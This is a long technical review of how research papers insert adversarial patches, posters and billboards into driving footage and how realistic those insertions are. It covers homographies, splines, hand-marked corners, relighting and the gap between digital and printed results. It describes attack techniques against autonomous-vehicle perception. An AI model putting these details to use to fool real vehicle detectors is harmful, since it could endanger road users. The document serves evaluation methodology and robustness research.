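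Part of any such drop comes from covering the object. In a separate test of whether one pattern would work on unseen images and other models, the team controlled for this by comparing it with a random pattern of the same size. A patch tuned on FCOS3D still cut the accuracy of PETR, another 2022 model, by more than 70% relative to the random pattern.

### Patches fixed in three dimensions

In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the full procedure of projected corners and a homography to create what they called a 3D consistent patch. The patch has a position in the world, which determines where it appears in each camera's image. This matters because the six nuScenes cameras overlap slightly at their edges, so a vehicle in the overlap appears in two images from different angles. If each image had a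 separate flat overlay, the detector could receive two views of the patch that no single physical object could produce.

In a test on objects in these overlaps, patches covering 10% of each object reduced BEVFormer's NDS from 45.0 to 9.6. The patch was consistent across cameras but not over time, because the researchers designed a new pattern for each frame. They also set the patch at right angles to the line of sight.

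Another test required this because Zhu and colleagues attached patches to the surfaces of every object in a scene and kept each pattern unchanged throughout the sequence. The table compares the results with those from an earlier test in the same paper, where they put flat patches at the projected box centres and designed new ones for every frame. All patches are the 10% size, and the scores are NDS out of 100.

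| Detector | No patch | New flat patch in each frame | Same 3D patch through the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (2021) | 37.7 | 11.8 | 15.3 |
| BEVDet (2021) | 37.2 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| DETR3D (2021) | 42.2 | 12.5 | 23.2 |
| BEVDepth (2022) | 40.4 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| BEVFormer (2022) | 47.9 | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| TransFusion (2022), with lidar | 70.9 | 60.1 | 66.4 |
| BEVFusion (2022), with lidar | 71.4 | 49.5 | 60.7 |

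Every detector did better against the patch that stayed the same across frames, and this was also true at the 5% size. Frame-by-frame tests therefore seem to overstate what a printed patch can do, by a wide margin for BEVFormer. The two tests also differ in where the patches sit and how the team designed them, so consistency over time may not explain the whole gap. Even the fixed patch had an advantage that a real attacker would lack, because the team designed it on the scene they tested it in. The paper reports no random-pattern control for these tests.

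Detectors that combine several frames are especially sensitive to which frames contain the patch. Zhu and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's resistance to its memory of earlier frames. Xie and colleagues found two such detectors more robust than their single-frame versions, but they attacked only the current frame and left the earlier ones clean. A real patch would normally appear in the earlier frames too. When Xie and colleagues attacked every frame of the larger BEVFormer, the version with memory scored slightly lower than the one without, at 0.145 against 0.159.

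### Posters on the road surface

Correct perspective is much more important for a pattern that lies on the road. In November 2025, Wang, He and colleagues published *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, which tests posters that cause false vehicle detections. The posters measure 2 by 4 metres and resemble asphalt so that drivers overlook them. The team placed them in nuScenes images 7 to 10 metres from the car, within 5° of straight ahead or straight behind.

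With the nuScenes focal length and a camera 1.5 metres above a level road, a poster centred 8.5 metres ahead is 390 pixels wide at its near edge and 241 at its far edge. Its 4-metre length takes up only 111 pixels of image height. If it were centred 20 metres ahead, it would be 19 pixels high, or about 8 after BEVDet shrinks the image to 704 pixels across.

The method projects the object's four corners into the image. For each pixel between them, it then finds where the line of sight meets a horizontal plane at road height. nuScenes does not label the road height at each spot, so Wang, He and colleagues used the bottom of the nearest annotated object's box. If that estimate is 10 centimetres too high, a poster meant to lie 8.5 metres away appears to lie on the road 9.1 metres away.

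This error matters for the scoring because an attack counted as a success if the detector reported an object within a set distance of the poster's centre, with a confidence above 0.1. Over 2,000 placements, the success rate against one version of BEVDet was 62.6% with a tolerance of 2 metres and 23.3% with half a metre. With the 2-metre tolerance, the rate ranged from 37.3% to 62.6% across six versions of three detectors. A random pattern reached at most 8.0%, and an image without a poster at most 1.5%. The confidence threshold is low, so a driving system that required higher confidence would act on fewer of these false vehicles.

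The 62.6% success rate also depends on tuning each poster to its test scene. Without that tuning, posters from the generator succeeded 23.4% of the time, which better indicates how a road-like poster printed once and used anywhere would perform. An older, much more conspicuous design that used one fixed pattern for all scenes reached 91.0%, so a fixed poster can work well if it doesn't have to look like a road.

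To test a printed poster, the team had to train a new detector for its own camera, because these detectors depend on the camera's intrinsics. The poster succeeded in 49.4% of 344 attempts in sunlight and 28.3% of 276 in shade. The camera, detector and poster all differed from those in the nuScenes test, so comparing these rates with the digital ones does not show how accurate the rendering was.

### How placement filters limit a result

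*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026) targets planners, which choose the car's path from camera images, rather than detectors. It uses NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded traffic. A program projects the annotated 3D boxes of nearby vehicles into the camera image and puts a patch on the closest vehicle that qualifies. The vehicle must be 5 to 10 metres in front of the car, have the dimensions of a car, bus or truck, and have a projected box at least 50 pixels long on its shorter side. The program resizes the patch to half the box's width and height and pastes it at the centre. The paper describes no perspective warp at this step, although the process for designing the patch includes random rotations and shearing.

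The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault, averaged over half of the benchmark's test drives.

| Planner (all 2025) | No patch | Random pattern | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random pattern barely changed the collision rates, so covering part of the vehicle does not explain the increase. The paper's attack success rate (ASR) is much less informative because Bouzidi and colleagues count any reduction in the driving score as a success. By that definition, the random pattern succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases and the adversarial patch in 51% to 69%.

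The main text describes a single patch for all scenes, but the appendix describes a separate patch for each drive, designed and tested on the same scenes. If the appendix is right, the reported collision rates may be higher than these patches would cause on a new road.

The distance filter limits the result far more than the pixel filter does. If NAVSIM's camera had the nuScenes focal length, a car 1.5 metres tall would measure 190 pixels at 10 metres and 50 at 38 metres, so nearly every car within 10 metres passes the pixel filter. A patch half as wide as a 1.8-metre-wide car would be 114 pixels across at 10 metres. The planner receives the stitched camera images at roughly a third of their original size, so in its input the patch would be about 37 pixels across at 10 metres and 12 at 30 metres.

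The collision rates therefore apply to moments when a patched vehicle is already close. The study discards scenes without such a vehicle, so the rates are not the chance of a collision per drive or per encounter. They also don't cover the approach. A car travelling at 25 mph needs 10.4 metres to stop even at SysAdv's maximum deceleration, so a driving system approaching a stationary vehicle would have to react before entering the test range. The range is more relevant to slow queues, or to following a car that is also moving.

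Wu and colleagues found with their printed patch that results at close range were a poor guide to results further away. When Wang, He and colleagues tried their posters on KITTI, another driving dataset, the posters worked best between 9 and 10 metres. Closer than that, part of the poster could be outside the picture, and further away it covered too few pixels. It is reasonable to filter out frames where an attack could not work anyway, but a paper that does this should report how many frames it removed and give results by distance.

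### What the calibration leaves out

The matrices can project any coordinates, including those of a sign inside a wall or in the middle of a lane. Placing a sign also requires the height of the ground. On a road that climbs at 5%, the surface 20 metres ahead is 1 metre higher than the road under the car. A sign placed there as if the road were level would appear 63 pixels too low, which is more than its own height. The road posters avoid most of these problems because the 5° limit keeps their centres within 0.9 metres of the car's centre line, and the program rejects spots that overlap annotated objects. For roadside signs, someone has to check the location or take it from a map.

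A vehicle already in the recording is a plausible place for a patch, but something may be in front of it. The *Off the Rails* program chooses the nearest vehicle that passes its filters, which makes an obstruction less likely. But it ignores pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles closer than 5 metres, so the patch can still appear on top of one of them.

Camera calibration contains no information about light. A sign inserted in deep shade therefore keeps the colours of its image file unless it is relit, meaning that its brightness and colour are adjusted to match the scene. In the printed poster tests, results differed between sun and shade even though the team had varied brightness and contrast when designing the poster. This suggests that omitting relighting can change the result considerably.

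The rendering also leaves out motion blur. At 25 mph, the sign in the worked example moves across the image at about 106 pixels per second, which smears it by one pixel during a 10-millisecond exposure. At 10 metres, the smear is four pixels. A turn at 10° per second would add about two pixels in either case. This hardly matters for a coarse pattern, but a patch that depends on fine detail could appear sharper in the digital test than it would on the road.

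Finally, the annotated boxes exist only for the keyframes, twice a second. Placing a patch on a moving vehicle also requires the vehicle's position between keyframes, though a fixed sign or poster is unaffected. Reusing the last box would leave the patch up to 4.7 metres behind its correct position on a car travelling at 25 mph. Interpolating between the two nearest boxes is much more accurate. If the vehicle brakes steadily at 3.4 m/s² in a straight line and both boxes are correct, the error is at most 11 centimetres.

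## Placing patches at points marked by hand

Camera-based rendering needs the object's position and dimensions in metres. Nobody has those measurements for a patch on a walking person's shirt, and phone or dashcam videos often lack camera calibration. The evaluator can instead film the real shirt, sign or billboard that would carry the patch and have a person mark points on it in every frame. A program then fits a mapping from the patch's pattern to the marked points and replaces the pixels between them with the pattern.

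### Four corners on a flat surface

On a flat carrier, four corners marked by hand determine the homography just as four projected corners do, and the warping and blending are the same. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, used this method to design a printed rim around a licence plate that makes a plate-reading program fail. They marked the plate's corners in 300 photographs of one car. To find the rim's outer edge, their program enlarged the marked shape 1.6 times about its centre, and a mask kept the plate visible. This also enlarges marking errors, so if one plate corner is marked 2 pixels off, the matching rim corner is off by about 2.9 pixels.

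When the team's design process left out the homography, which accounts for the plate's perspective, the program read more than twice as many plates correctly in the digital test.

Marked corners don't record the lighting in a scene, however. The rim reduced correct readings by 72.5% when it was inserted into photographs and by 49.2% when it was printed, although the two figures come from different sets of photographs. At night with a camera flash, the printed rim increased correct readings by 35%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the rim helped the program find the plate, and that the flash made the plate's reflective surface very bright and easy to read.

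Researchers in planar tracking, the task of following a flat object through a video, have developed more careful marking procedures. For *Planar Object Tracking in the Wild* (2017), a program first estimated the object's position in each frame. The annotator then chose four of eight reference points, adjusted them by hand and refitted the homography. The eight points were the four corners and four points near the middle of the edges, which helped when something hid a corner. Evaluators who insert patches have the same problem when a passing car covers part of a sign.

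### Billboards with coloured corners

Painting a billboard's corners makes them easier to find. Zhou, Li and colleagues (*DeepBillboard*, 2018) designed billboards to mislead steering models, neural networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. They set up a 6-by-4-foot board beside a campus road, first in white with black corners and then in gold with blue corners. They drove past each version at 10 mph, starting about 100 feet away, in separate drives along the centre, left and right of the lane.

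The contrasting corners gave the board's position in each frame, and its plain surface served as a colour reference. If a yellow with RGB values of (255, 255, 0) appeared in the video as (200, 200, 0), the program corrected for the difference of 55 in red and green. A marked board can therefore supply some of the lighting information that calibration does not provide.

The team then put the finished pattern on the board and drove past it at 20 mph. The table compares the average steering error the program predicted from the first videos with the error in the new videos.

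| Weather and direction of error | Predicted | Printed billboard | Share of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 38% |
| Sunny, right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 77% |
| Dusk, left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 63% |
| Dusk, right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 32% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 50% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 56% |

Zhou and colleagues write that the printed result was often only slightly smaller than the prediction, but their figures show that it was between a quarter and two thirds smaller. Inaccurate insertion may explain only part of this gap, because the predictions come from the same videos the team used to design the patterns, and a pattern usually does worse on other footage.

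Researchers can't paint the corners of a billboard in an existing recording, so for seven scenes from driving datasets, Zhou and colleagues followed the four corners with the motion tracker in Adobe After Effects, a video-editing program. They corrected the positions by hand where the tracker drifted. The scenes contained 252 images, and the billboards ranged from 21 by 22 to 173 by 223 pixels.

### Thin-plate splines for cloth

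A homography keeps straight lines straight, so it cannot reproduce a fold in a shirt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, used a thin-plate spline instead. This is a smooth mapping that passes through any number of matched points, called control points, and bends as little as possible between them. For a pixel p at position (x, y), the horizontal displacement is

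Δ(p) = a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>y + Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub> U(‖p − p<sub>i</sub>‖), with U(r) = r² log r

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the position of control point i before the cloth moves, and ‖p − p<sub>i</sub>‖ is its distance from the pixel. The three a terms shift, stretch and slant the whole pattern, and each c<sub>i</sub> adds a bend centred on control point i. A second equation of the same form gives the vertical displacement.

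With n control points, each equation has n + 3 unknowns. The known displacements of the control points give n conditions. Three more conditions set the sums of c<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> to zero, so that the a terms account for overall shifts and stretches. The program can then find the unknowns by solving a system of linear equations.

If a fold pushes the centre of a square patch 10 pixels sideways but leaves its corners in place, a homography fitted to the corners moves no part of the patch. A spline with the centre as a fifth control point moves the centre by the full 10 pixels and a point halfway between the centre and a corner by 5.9. The spline only represents folds that its control points capture, so with the four corners alone it would also leave the patch unchanged.

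Cloth needs many control points, too many to mark by hand. Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it, which gave them 2,003 frames. A program detected up to 128 checkerboard intersections in each frame, or about 256,000 in total. A person marked only the four corners of the cloth region, and the program used these to roughly align two frames. It then paired each intersection in one frame with the nearest one in the other and fitted a spline to the pairs.

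The team designed patterns with and without the spline. They inserted the patterns into test videos, and also printed them on shirts and filmed people wearing them. For comparison, they tested an older patch that its designers had shown on cardboard. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Pattern | YOLOv2, inserted | YOLOv2, printed | Faster R-CNN, inserted | Faster R-CNN, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
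| Designed with the spline | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Designed without the spline | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Older patch | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |

These rates count every frame, but the detectors found people in normal clothes more than 97% of the time, so ordinary misses add little to them. The digital test ranked the three patterns correctly, and in five of the six comparisons the printed shirt's rate was about three quarters of the digital rate. The printed videos were filmed on another day and partly in other places, so the gap isn't purely a rendering error.

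The digital ranking did not hold in print when patterns differed in fine detail. With a weaker smoothness setting, the attack success rate against YOLOv2 rose to 82% in the digital test but fell to 51% in print. Xu and colleagues suggest that a real camera may not record the sharper pattern well. The spline puts the pattern in the right place, but the inserted copy can still be sharper than a camera would have captured it.

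### The pedestrian test in SysAdv

For the SysAdv paper, Wang and colleagues adapted the T-shirt attack to driving. They filmed pedestrians in video segments of about 200 frames and marked four corner points for the patch by hand. They printed their stop signs but inserted the shirt patches digitally. The detection rates from these composites set how often a simulated car failed to detect a pedestrian.

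The paper says the test follows the T-shirt study's set-up but mentions only the four corner points. Without a checkerboard or other extra points, the inserted patch would stay flat, like a board held in front of the chest.

The table gives the ASR at selected distances, first for the original T-shirt attack and then for the version designed with SysAdv's range and weighting of sizes.

| Detector | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 40–45 m |
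|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0%, 0% | 31%, 34% | 86%, 89% | 96%, 92% | 100%, 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 0%, 0% | 4%, 34% | 32%, 88% | 76%, 91% | 95%, 88% |
| YOLOv5 | 7%, 1% | 17%, 62% | 37%, 75% | 37%, 58% | 92%, 61% |

Between 10 and 20 metres, the SysAdv version did much better against YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. This comparison is useful even though the patches were never printed, because both versions went through the same procedure.

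The rates themselves are harder to trust. Xu and colleagues' printed shirt worked well up to about 4 metres, and beyond 7 metres their camera could not record the pattern clearly. In the SysAdv test, the original attack was nearly useless at 5 to 10 metres and seemed to improve with distance. The two studies used different footage, but the most likely reason for the opposite trends is that detectors often miss distant pedestrians even without a patch. The SysAdv paper gives no detection rates for pedestrians without a patch, so readers can't separate those misses from the patch's effect. Those misses can't explain the whole result, since at 40 to 45 metres YOLOv5 still found 39% of the pedestrians with the SysAdv patch and only 8% of those with the original.

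### Marking headlights in nuScenes

Hand marking is also useful in datasets with full calibration, such as nuScenes. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied how small scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover affect models that estimate distance from a single image. They simulated a lens effect rather than inserting an object into the scene. A bright light shining through a scratch produces a streak in the picture, so the simulation needs the position of each bright spot, but the nuScenes annotations do not include headlights or reflections on bodywork.

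The team took 892 frames from 33 nuScenes scenes and marked the bright regions on one target vehicle per frame by hand. They used the vehicle's annotated 3D box to locate where to read the model's distance estimate, and lidar measurements for the true distance. In night scenes, scratches designed to mislead the models made one model estimate that vehicles were 32% closer on average and another that they were 36% farther away. Random scratches changed the two models' estimates by 3% and 6%.

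The simulation centres the streak at the point on the scratch line nearest to the bright spot, so the effect of a marking error depends on its direction. A click 2 pixels too far along the line moves the streak by 2 pixels, while a click 2 pixels off at right angles to the line changes only the streak's brightness.

### What a 2-pixel error does

When a person marks the corners of a sign, the same error in pixels matters more the smaller the sign appears in the image. With the nuScenes focal length, a 0.75-metre sign is 20 pixels wide at 47.5 metres and 100 pixels wide at 9.5 metres. The table shows the effect of misplacing every corner by 2 pixels horizontally, vertically or both.

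| Error | Sign 20 px wide | Sign 100 px wide |
|---|---|---|
| All corners 2 px too far right | Patch off by 10% of the width (7.5 cm) | Patch off by 2% (1.5 cm) |
| Left and right edges each 2 px too far out | 20% too wide, like a sign at 39.6 m | 4% too wide, like a sign at 9.1 m |
| All four edges 2 px too far out | Area 44% too large | Area 8% too large |

Errors at different corners usually partly cancel. If each corner's horizontal error is random, with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the standard deviation of the sign's average width is also 2 pixels, which is 10% of the small sign's width and 2% of the large one's.

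A misplaced corner mark also distorts the perspective. Raising one top corner of the small sign by 2 pixels makes the side edge below it 10% taller than the opposite edge. On a real flat sign of this size at 47.5 metres, the near edge would look at most 1.6% taller than the far edge, even if the sign were almost edge-on. On the large sign, the same mistake makes one edge 2% taller, which matches the perspective of a sign turned by about 15°. For a distant sign that faces the road, it is therefore safer to use the four marks only to estimate position and size, not perspective.

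Marking errors that vary from frame to frame also make the patch jitter. Tracking the points between frames reduces the jitter, but a tracker can drift, so someone still has to check the result.

Marking points on the full-resolution image reduces placement error. A 2-pixel error in a 1600-pixel image shrinks to about half a pixel when the image is resized to a 416-pixel detector input. The sign at 20 metres is only 12 pixels wide in that input, so a 2-pixel error made by marking the smaller image directly would be a sixth of the sign's width.

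### How accurate annotators are, and how long they take

Two pixels is a realistic error for careful work. *TAP-Vid* (2022), a benchmark for tracking points through video, tested its annotators on computer-generated clips with known correct positions. With help from a program that estimated the motion, they placed 87% of points within 2 pixels and 96% within 4. On real videos, two annotators tracking the same point differed by 1.46 pixels on average, measured at a resolution of 256 by 256. That is 0.6% of the image width, or about 9 pixels in a nuScenes image. A sign's corners are probably easier to locate than arbitrary points on moving objects, so the error in marking them is likely to be smaller.

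None of the patch studies above reports how closely two annotators agreed. The T-shirt study, DeepBillboard, SysAdv and the study of scratched lenses give no annotation time. Kalidasu and Ganapathy report that marking licence plates with software assistance took less than 3 seconds per image, and that one person finished all 300 images within several hours. At 3 seconds each, 300 images would take only 15 minutes, so the quoted speed probably leaves out much of the work.

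If SysAdv's pedestrian videos had one segment for each of the nine distance ranges in its results, they contained about 1,800 frames and 7,200 corner points. At 3 seconds per frame, marking the corners would take an hour and a half. More careful annotation takes far longer. The *TAP-Vid* annotators needed 36 minutes for a two-second clip with the program's help and 50 minutes without it. For *PlanarTrack* (2023), a dataset of flat objects in video, people marked the corners in every frame, and two experts then checked the results, sometimes over several rounds.

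Even those checks left errors. *Segmentation-Guided Homography Estimation for Long-Term Planar Tracking* (2026) reports re-marking the first frames of the *PlanarTrack* test videos because the original outlines did not follow the objects' edges precisely. The errors were fairly small, but correcting them significantly changed the measured performance of tracking programs.

The distance between two people's clicks does not show how much the difference affects a model's output. *Ground-truth or DAER* (Lemmer and Corso, 2020) collected 6,042 clicks on vehicle parts from paid online workers, for a model that uses a click to help estimate the camera's viewpoint. In some images, a click close to the correct point caused a larger error than one farther away. For inserted patches, a more direct check is to have two people mark the same sample of frames, insert the patch at both sets of points and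 compare the detector's results. The sample should include many distant signs, where marking errors are largest relative to the object.

### What the footage covers

Marking by hand places the patch where a real object, such as a sign, appears in the recording. The sign's position in the frame already reflects its height, the slope of the road, and the car's turning and bouncing. The evaluator does not need the camera's focal length, the car's position or a map of the road, so errors in them cannot misplace the patch.

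However, the test covers only what someone filmed. A sign marked by hand has to stay where it was in the footage, whereas calculating its position would allow any distance and either side of the road. Zhou and colleagues had to drive three routes past their billboard to cover small changes in the car's path. Objects in a phone video may also differ in size and sharpness from how a car's camera would record them at the same distance.

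The mix of sizes depends on how the evaluator films and selects frames. A video of an approach at a steady speed already has the realistic 1/s² distribution of sizes. An evaluator who pools separate segments with equal numbers of frames should weight each frame by the length of road it represents to get the same distribution.

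## Testing the realism of inserted patches on real road signs

Marking corners by hand is practical for a few hundred frames but slow for thousands. For REAP (Realistic Adversarial Patch), Hingun and colleagues wrote a program that finds the corners of road signs, then checked its output by eye. They prepared 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photographs so that an evaluator can insert any patch at roughly the right angle and brightness. They also photographed printed patches to see how closely the inserted copies resemble them.

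### From a sign's outline to four points

The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 street-level images from around the world. It includes a mask marking the pixels of each traffic sign, but all signs share one label. Hingun and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a related dataset with more than 300 labelled sign types and used it to propose a type for each sign.

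The program traces the edge of the mask and takes its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. This fills in notches where an object or an annotation error has cut into the outline. The program then fits an ellipse, or a polygon if the ellipse fits poorly. If the resulting shape doesn't match the classifier's prediction, for example if it has four sides but the predicted sign is an octagon, the program flags the sign for a person to inspect.

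For most polygons, four predefined corners become the keypoints, and they determine a homography as corners marked by hand do. A triangle has only three corners, which are enough for an affine mapping. An affine mapping can shift, stretch and slant the patch, but it cannot make the nearer side larger relative to the farther one.

Round signs have the same limitation, although the program finds four points on them. These points are the ends of the ellipse's long and short axes, which lie symmetrically about the centre, so a homography to them from the matching points of a circle is always affine. By Hingun and colleagues' counts, circles and triangles make up 64% of the signs, so the full perspective mapping makes a difference for only about a third. An affine mapping loses little accuracy for distant signs, because their near and far edges appear almost equally tall.

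The benchmark has two versions. REAP sorts the signs into the 100 most common types. REAP-S sorts them into 11 groups by shape and size, such as octagons, circles and small rectangles. Each group has one standard physical size, so an evaluator can specify a patch's size in inches.

### Relighting with two numbers

Relighting in REAP multiplies every pixel value of the patch P by one number and adds another:

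P<sub>relit</sub> = αP + β

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The program pools the red, green and blue values of all pixels on the real sign, then sets β to their 20th percentile and α to the difference between their 80th and 20th percentiles.

Suppose a stop sign in shade has 20th and 80th percentiles of 0.15 and 0.55. Then β is 0.15 and α is 0.40. White on the patch becomes 0.40 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.55, and black becomes 0.15. Pure yellow, with RGB values of (1, 1, 0), becomes (0.55, 0.55, 0.15). The patch keeps its pattern but loses 60% of its contrast.

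Because the formula uses the same α and β for all three colours and for the whole patch, it cannot reproduce yellowish street lighting or a shadow across half the sign. It can also fail on signs that are nearly all white. If black lettering covers less than a fifth of the surface, both percentiles are shades of white, say 0.75 and 0.80. The patch would then have an α of 0.05 and turn almost uniformly pale grey, unlike a printed patch.

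After relighting, the program warps the patch and its mask together and blends them into the photograph. It adds no blur or camera noise, so a patch on a blurred sign can look sharper than the sign.

### Forty-four pairs of photographs

To test the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs, one from each REAP-S group, in four scenes with different lighting. They took each picture once with a printed patch and once without, which gave 44 pairs, and marked the keypoints of the signs and patches by hand. They then rendered the patch into the patch-free picture and measured the distance between the corners of the rendered and printed patches.

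| Mapping | Average corner error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (homography) | 1.13 | 0.41 |
| Affine | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| Shift and scale only | 1.72 | 1.19 |

The errors are root mean square distances, which the appendix describes as being in two-dimensional coordinates without naming a unit. If the unit is pixels, 1.13 would be 2.4% of the width of the 47-pixel stop sign in the earlier 20-metre example, but the paper does not give the pixel sizes of the photographed signs. People marked the signs' keypoints by hand, which probably caused some of the error. The test therefore measures the accuracy of the mapping and leaves out any error the program makes in finding the keypoints.

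For lighting, the team compared the percentile formula with two alternatives. One fits a polynomial that converts pixel values on a digital picture of the sign into those on the real sign. The other, colour transfer, matches the average and spread of the values. The team tried each in several colour spaces, which are ways of encoding a colour as numbers. The table gives each method's root mean square error in pixel values at its best setting.

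| Method | RGB | HSV | LAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.110 | 0.227 | 0.652 |
| Polynomial | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.161 |
| Colour transfer | – | 0.117 | 0.184 |

The percentile formula in RGB had the lowest error, but the next three results were within 0.01 of it, and the error varied much more than that between samples. Even the best result was off by 28 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The team also chose the settings using the same 44 pairs it scored them on, so errors on new photographs could be somewhat larger.

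The inserted patches look roughly right in position and colour. However, Hingun and colleagues report no detector results for the 44 pairs, so it remains untested whether the inserted patches fool a detector as often as the printed ones. In REAP the signs, streets and daylight are real, but every patch in the results below is rendered.

### Synthetic signs against real ones

Hingun and colleagues then used REAP-S to check the common shortcut of pasting a synthetic sign at a random place in a photograph. For each group of signs, they put a patch on one clean digital picture of a sign, then pasted the patched sign into 2,000 photographs, rotating it by up to 15°. They attacked Faster R-CNN (2015), YOLOF (2021) and DINO (2022), as well as versions with adversarial training, in which the detector learns from images that contain adversarial patches.

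The small patch is 10 by 10 inches, the medium patch is 10 by 20 inches, and the large patch consists of two medium patches. The table lists the ASR on synthetic signs first, then on the real signs of REAP-S.

| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1%, 39.2% | 88.3%, 56.1% | 99.6%, 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6%, 38.9% | 91.1%, 52.8% | 100%, 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9%, 28.0% | 72.6%, 38.4% | 96.4%, 83.5% |
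| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9%, 5.1% | 77.3%, 23.5% | 98.8%, 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4%, 12.7% | 81.7%, 34.7% | 98.9%, 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6%, 0.1% | 33.9%, 0.1% | 52.7%, 4.3% |

The synthetic test gave a higher rate in every case. It also made YOLOF seem much easier to fool than Faster R-CNN with the small patch, but the two were equally vulnerable on real signs.

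The choice of confidence thresholds may have widened the gap. The team set separate thresholds for the two tests so that each detector missed the same share of unpatched signs in both, about 20%. If unpatched synthetic signs are easy to detect, the threshold must be strict to produce that miss rate, and a small drop in confidence is then enough for the patch to count as successful. However, an earlier version of the paper used the same threshold for both tests and still found a large difference, where the small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 49.6% of synthetic signs and 24.7% of real ones.

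The results also vary widely between signs, which the averages don't show. This table gives the results for Faster R-CNN and the small patch on seven of the groups, along with the share of the sign that the patch covers at the size Hingun and colleagues assume.

| Sign | Assumed size | Share covered | ASR, synthetic | ASR, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rectangle | 915 × 1220 mm | 6% | 84.8% | 10.2% |
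| Octagon | 915 mm | 9% | 97.5% | 27.7% |
| Upside-down triangle | 1220 × 1072 mm | 10% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| Circle | 750 mm | 15% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| Square | 600 mm | 18% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Triangle | 900 × 789 mm | 18% | 99.5% | 65.7% |
| Small rectangle | 458 × 610 mm | 23% | 100% | 62.0% |

On real signs, the patch worked on most of the small signs and few of the large ones. This pattern was mostly absent from the synthetic test, where nearly every success rate was close to 100%. For octagons, the shape of a stop sign, the patch almost always worked in the synthetic test but worked on only about a quarter of real signs. The overall success rate of 39.2% on real signs gives each of the 11 groups equal weight. More than half of the signs are circles, and weighting the groups by their number of signs would lower the rate to about 32%.

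### Lighting matters more than geometry

Hingun and colleagues changed one part of the rendering at a time to find out which parts matter. They measured the effect with mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that averages detection quality over many thresholds. A lower score means a more effective patch.

| Rendering | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: perspective, 20th and 80th percentiles | 53.2 | 47.4 |
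| Affine instead of perspective | 51.1 | 47.2 |
| Shift and scale instead of perspective | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| No relighting | 39.3 | 30.6 |
| Relighting with the 5th and 95th percentiles | 47.4 | 41.7 |
| Relighting with the 30th and 70th percentiles | 53.3 | 50.4 |

Without relighting, the score fell by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 17 for YOLOF. Replacing the perspective mapping with a simple shift and scale lowered it by only 3 points for Faster R-CNN and 1 for YOLOF. A patch without relighting keeps its pure whites and strong colours even on a sign in deep shade, so it has more contrast than anything around it.

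Hingun and colleagues attribute the inflated synthetic results to the lack of relighting, but by their figures this explains only part of the inflation. Leaving out relighting raised the ASR by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF, while the small patch's synthetic and real results differed by 34 and 50 points, respectively. Dirt, partial obstruction and variation in the signs' size and design may account for some of the rest.

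For both detectors, the choice of percentiles changed the score more than the choice of geometry did. Percentiles closer to the middle give a smaller α and therefore a paler, weaker patch. The team chose the 20th and 80th percentiles because they gave the lowest pixel error on the 44 pairs. Pixel error tends to favour muted colours, which are never very far from the true ones, so this choice may make the patches slightly too weak.

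### How much the results say about the threat

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches "may present a smaller threat than previously believed". Their tables support this for small patches, though less strongly than their text suggests. They write in their conclusion that visible patches fool an undefended detector on less than 28% of signs. That roughly matches the result for DINO with the small patch, but the other two detectors were fooled on 39% of signs. They also write that the increase in missed signs on REAP-S is 8 to 12 percentage points, but their table shows 23 to 32.

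Large patches succeeded on 82% to 86% of real signs. Hingun and colleagues note that two well-known physical tests on stop signs used patches of about this size and also had high success rates, so REAP's results do not contradict them. They argue that anyone would notice such a patch and that it might soon be removed, but they did not test how quickly people notice or report patches.

The assumed sign sizes probably make the small patch look weaker than it is on ordinary streets. REAP uses the standard US sizes for expressways, which is 36 inches for a stop sign. On a 30-inch sign, the US minimum for single-lane roads, a real 10-inch patch would cover 13% of the surface, but REAP draws it as if it covered 9%. On a 48-inch sign, the real patch would cover only 5%, so REAP draws it too large. The photographs come from many countries and include no sign measurements, so nobody can correct the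 sizes afterwards.

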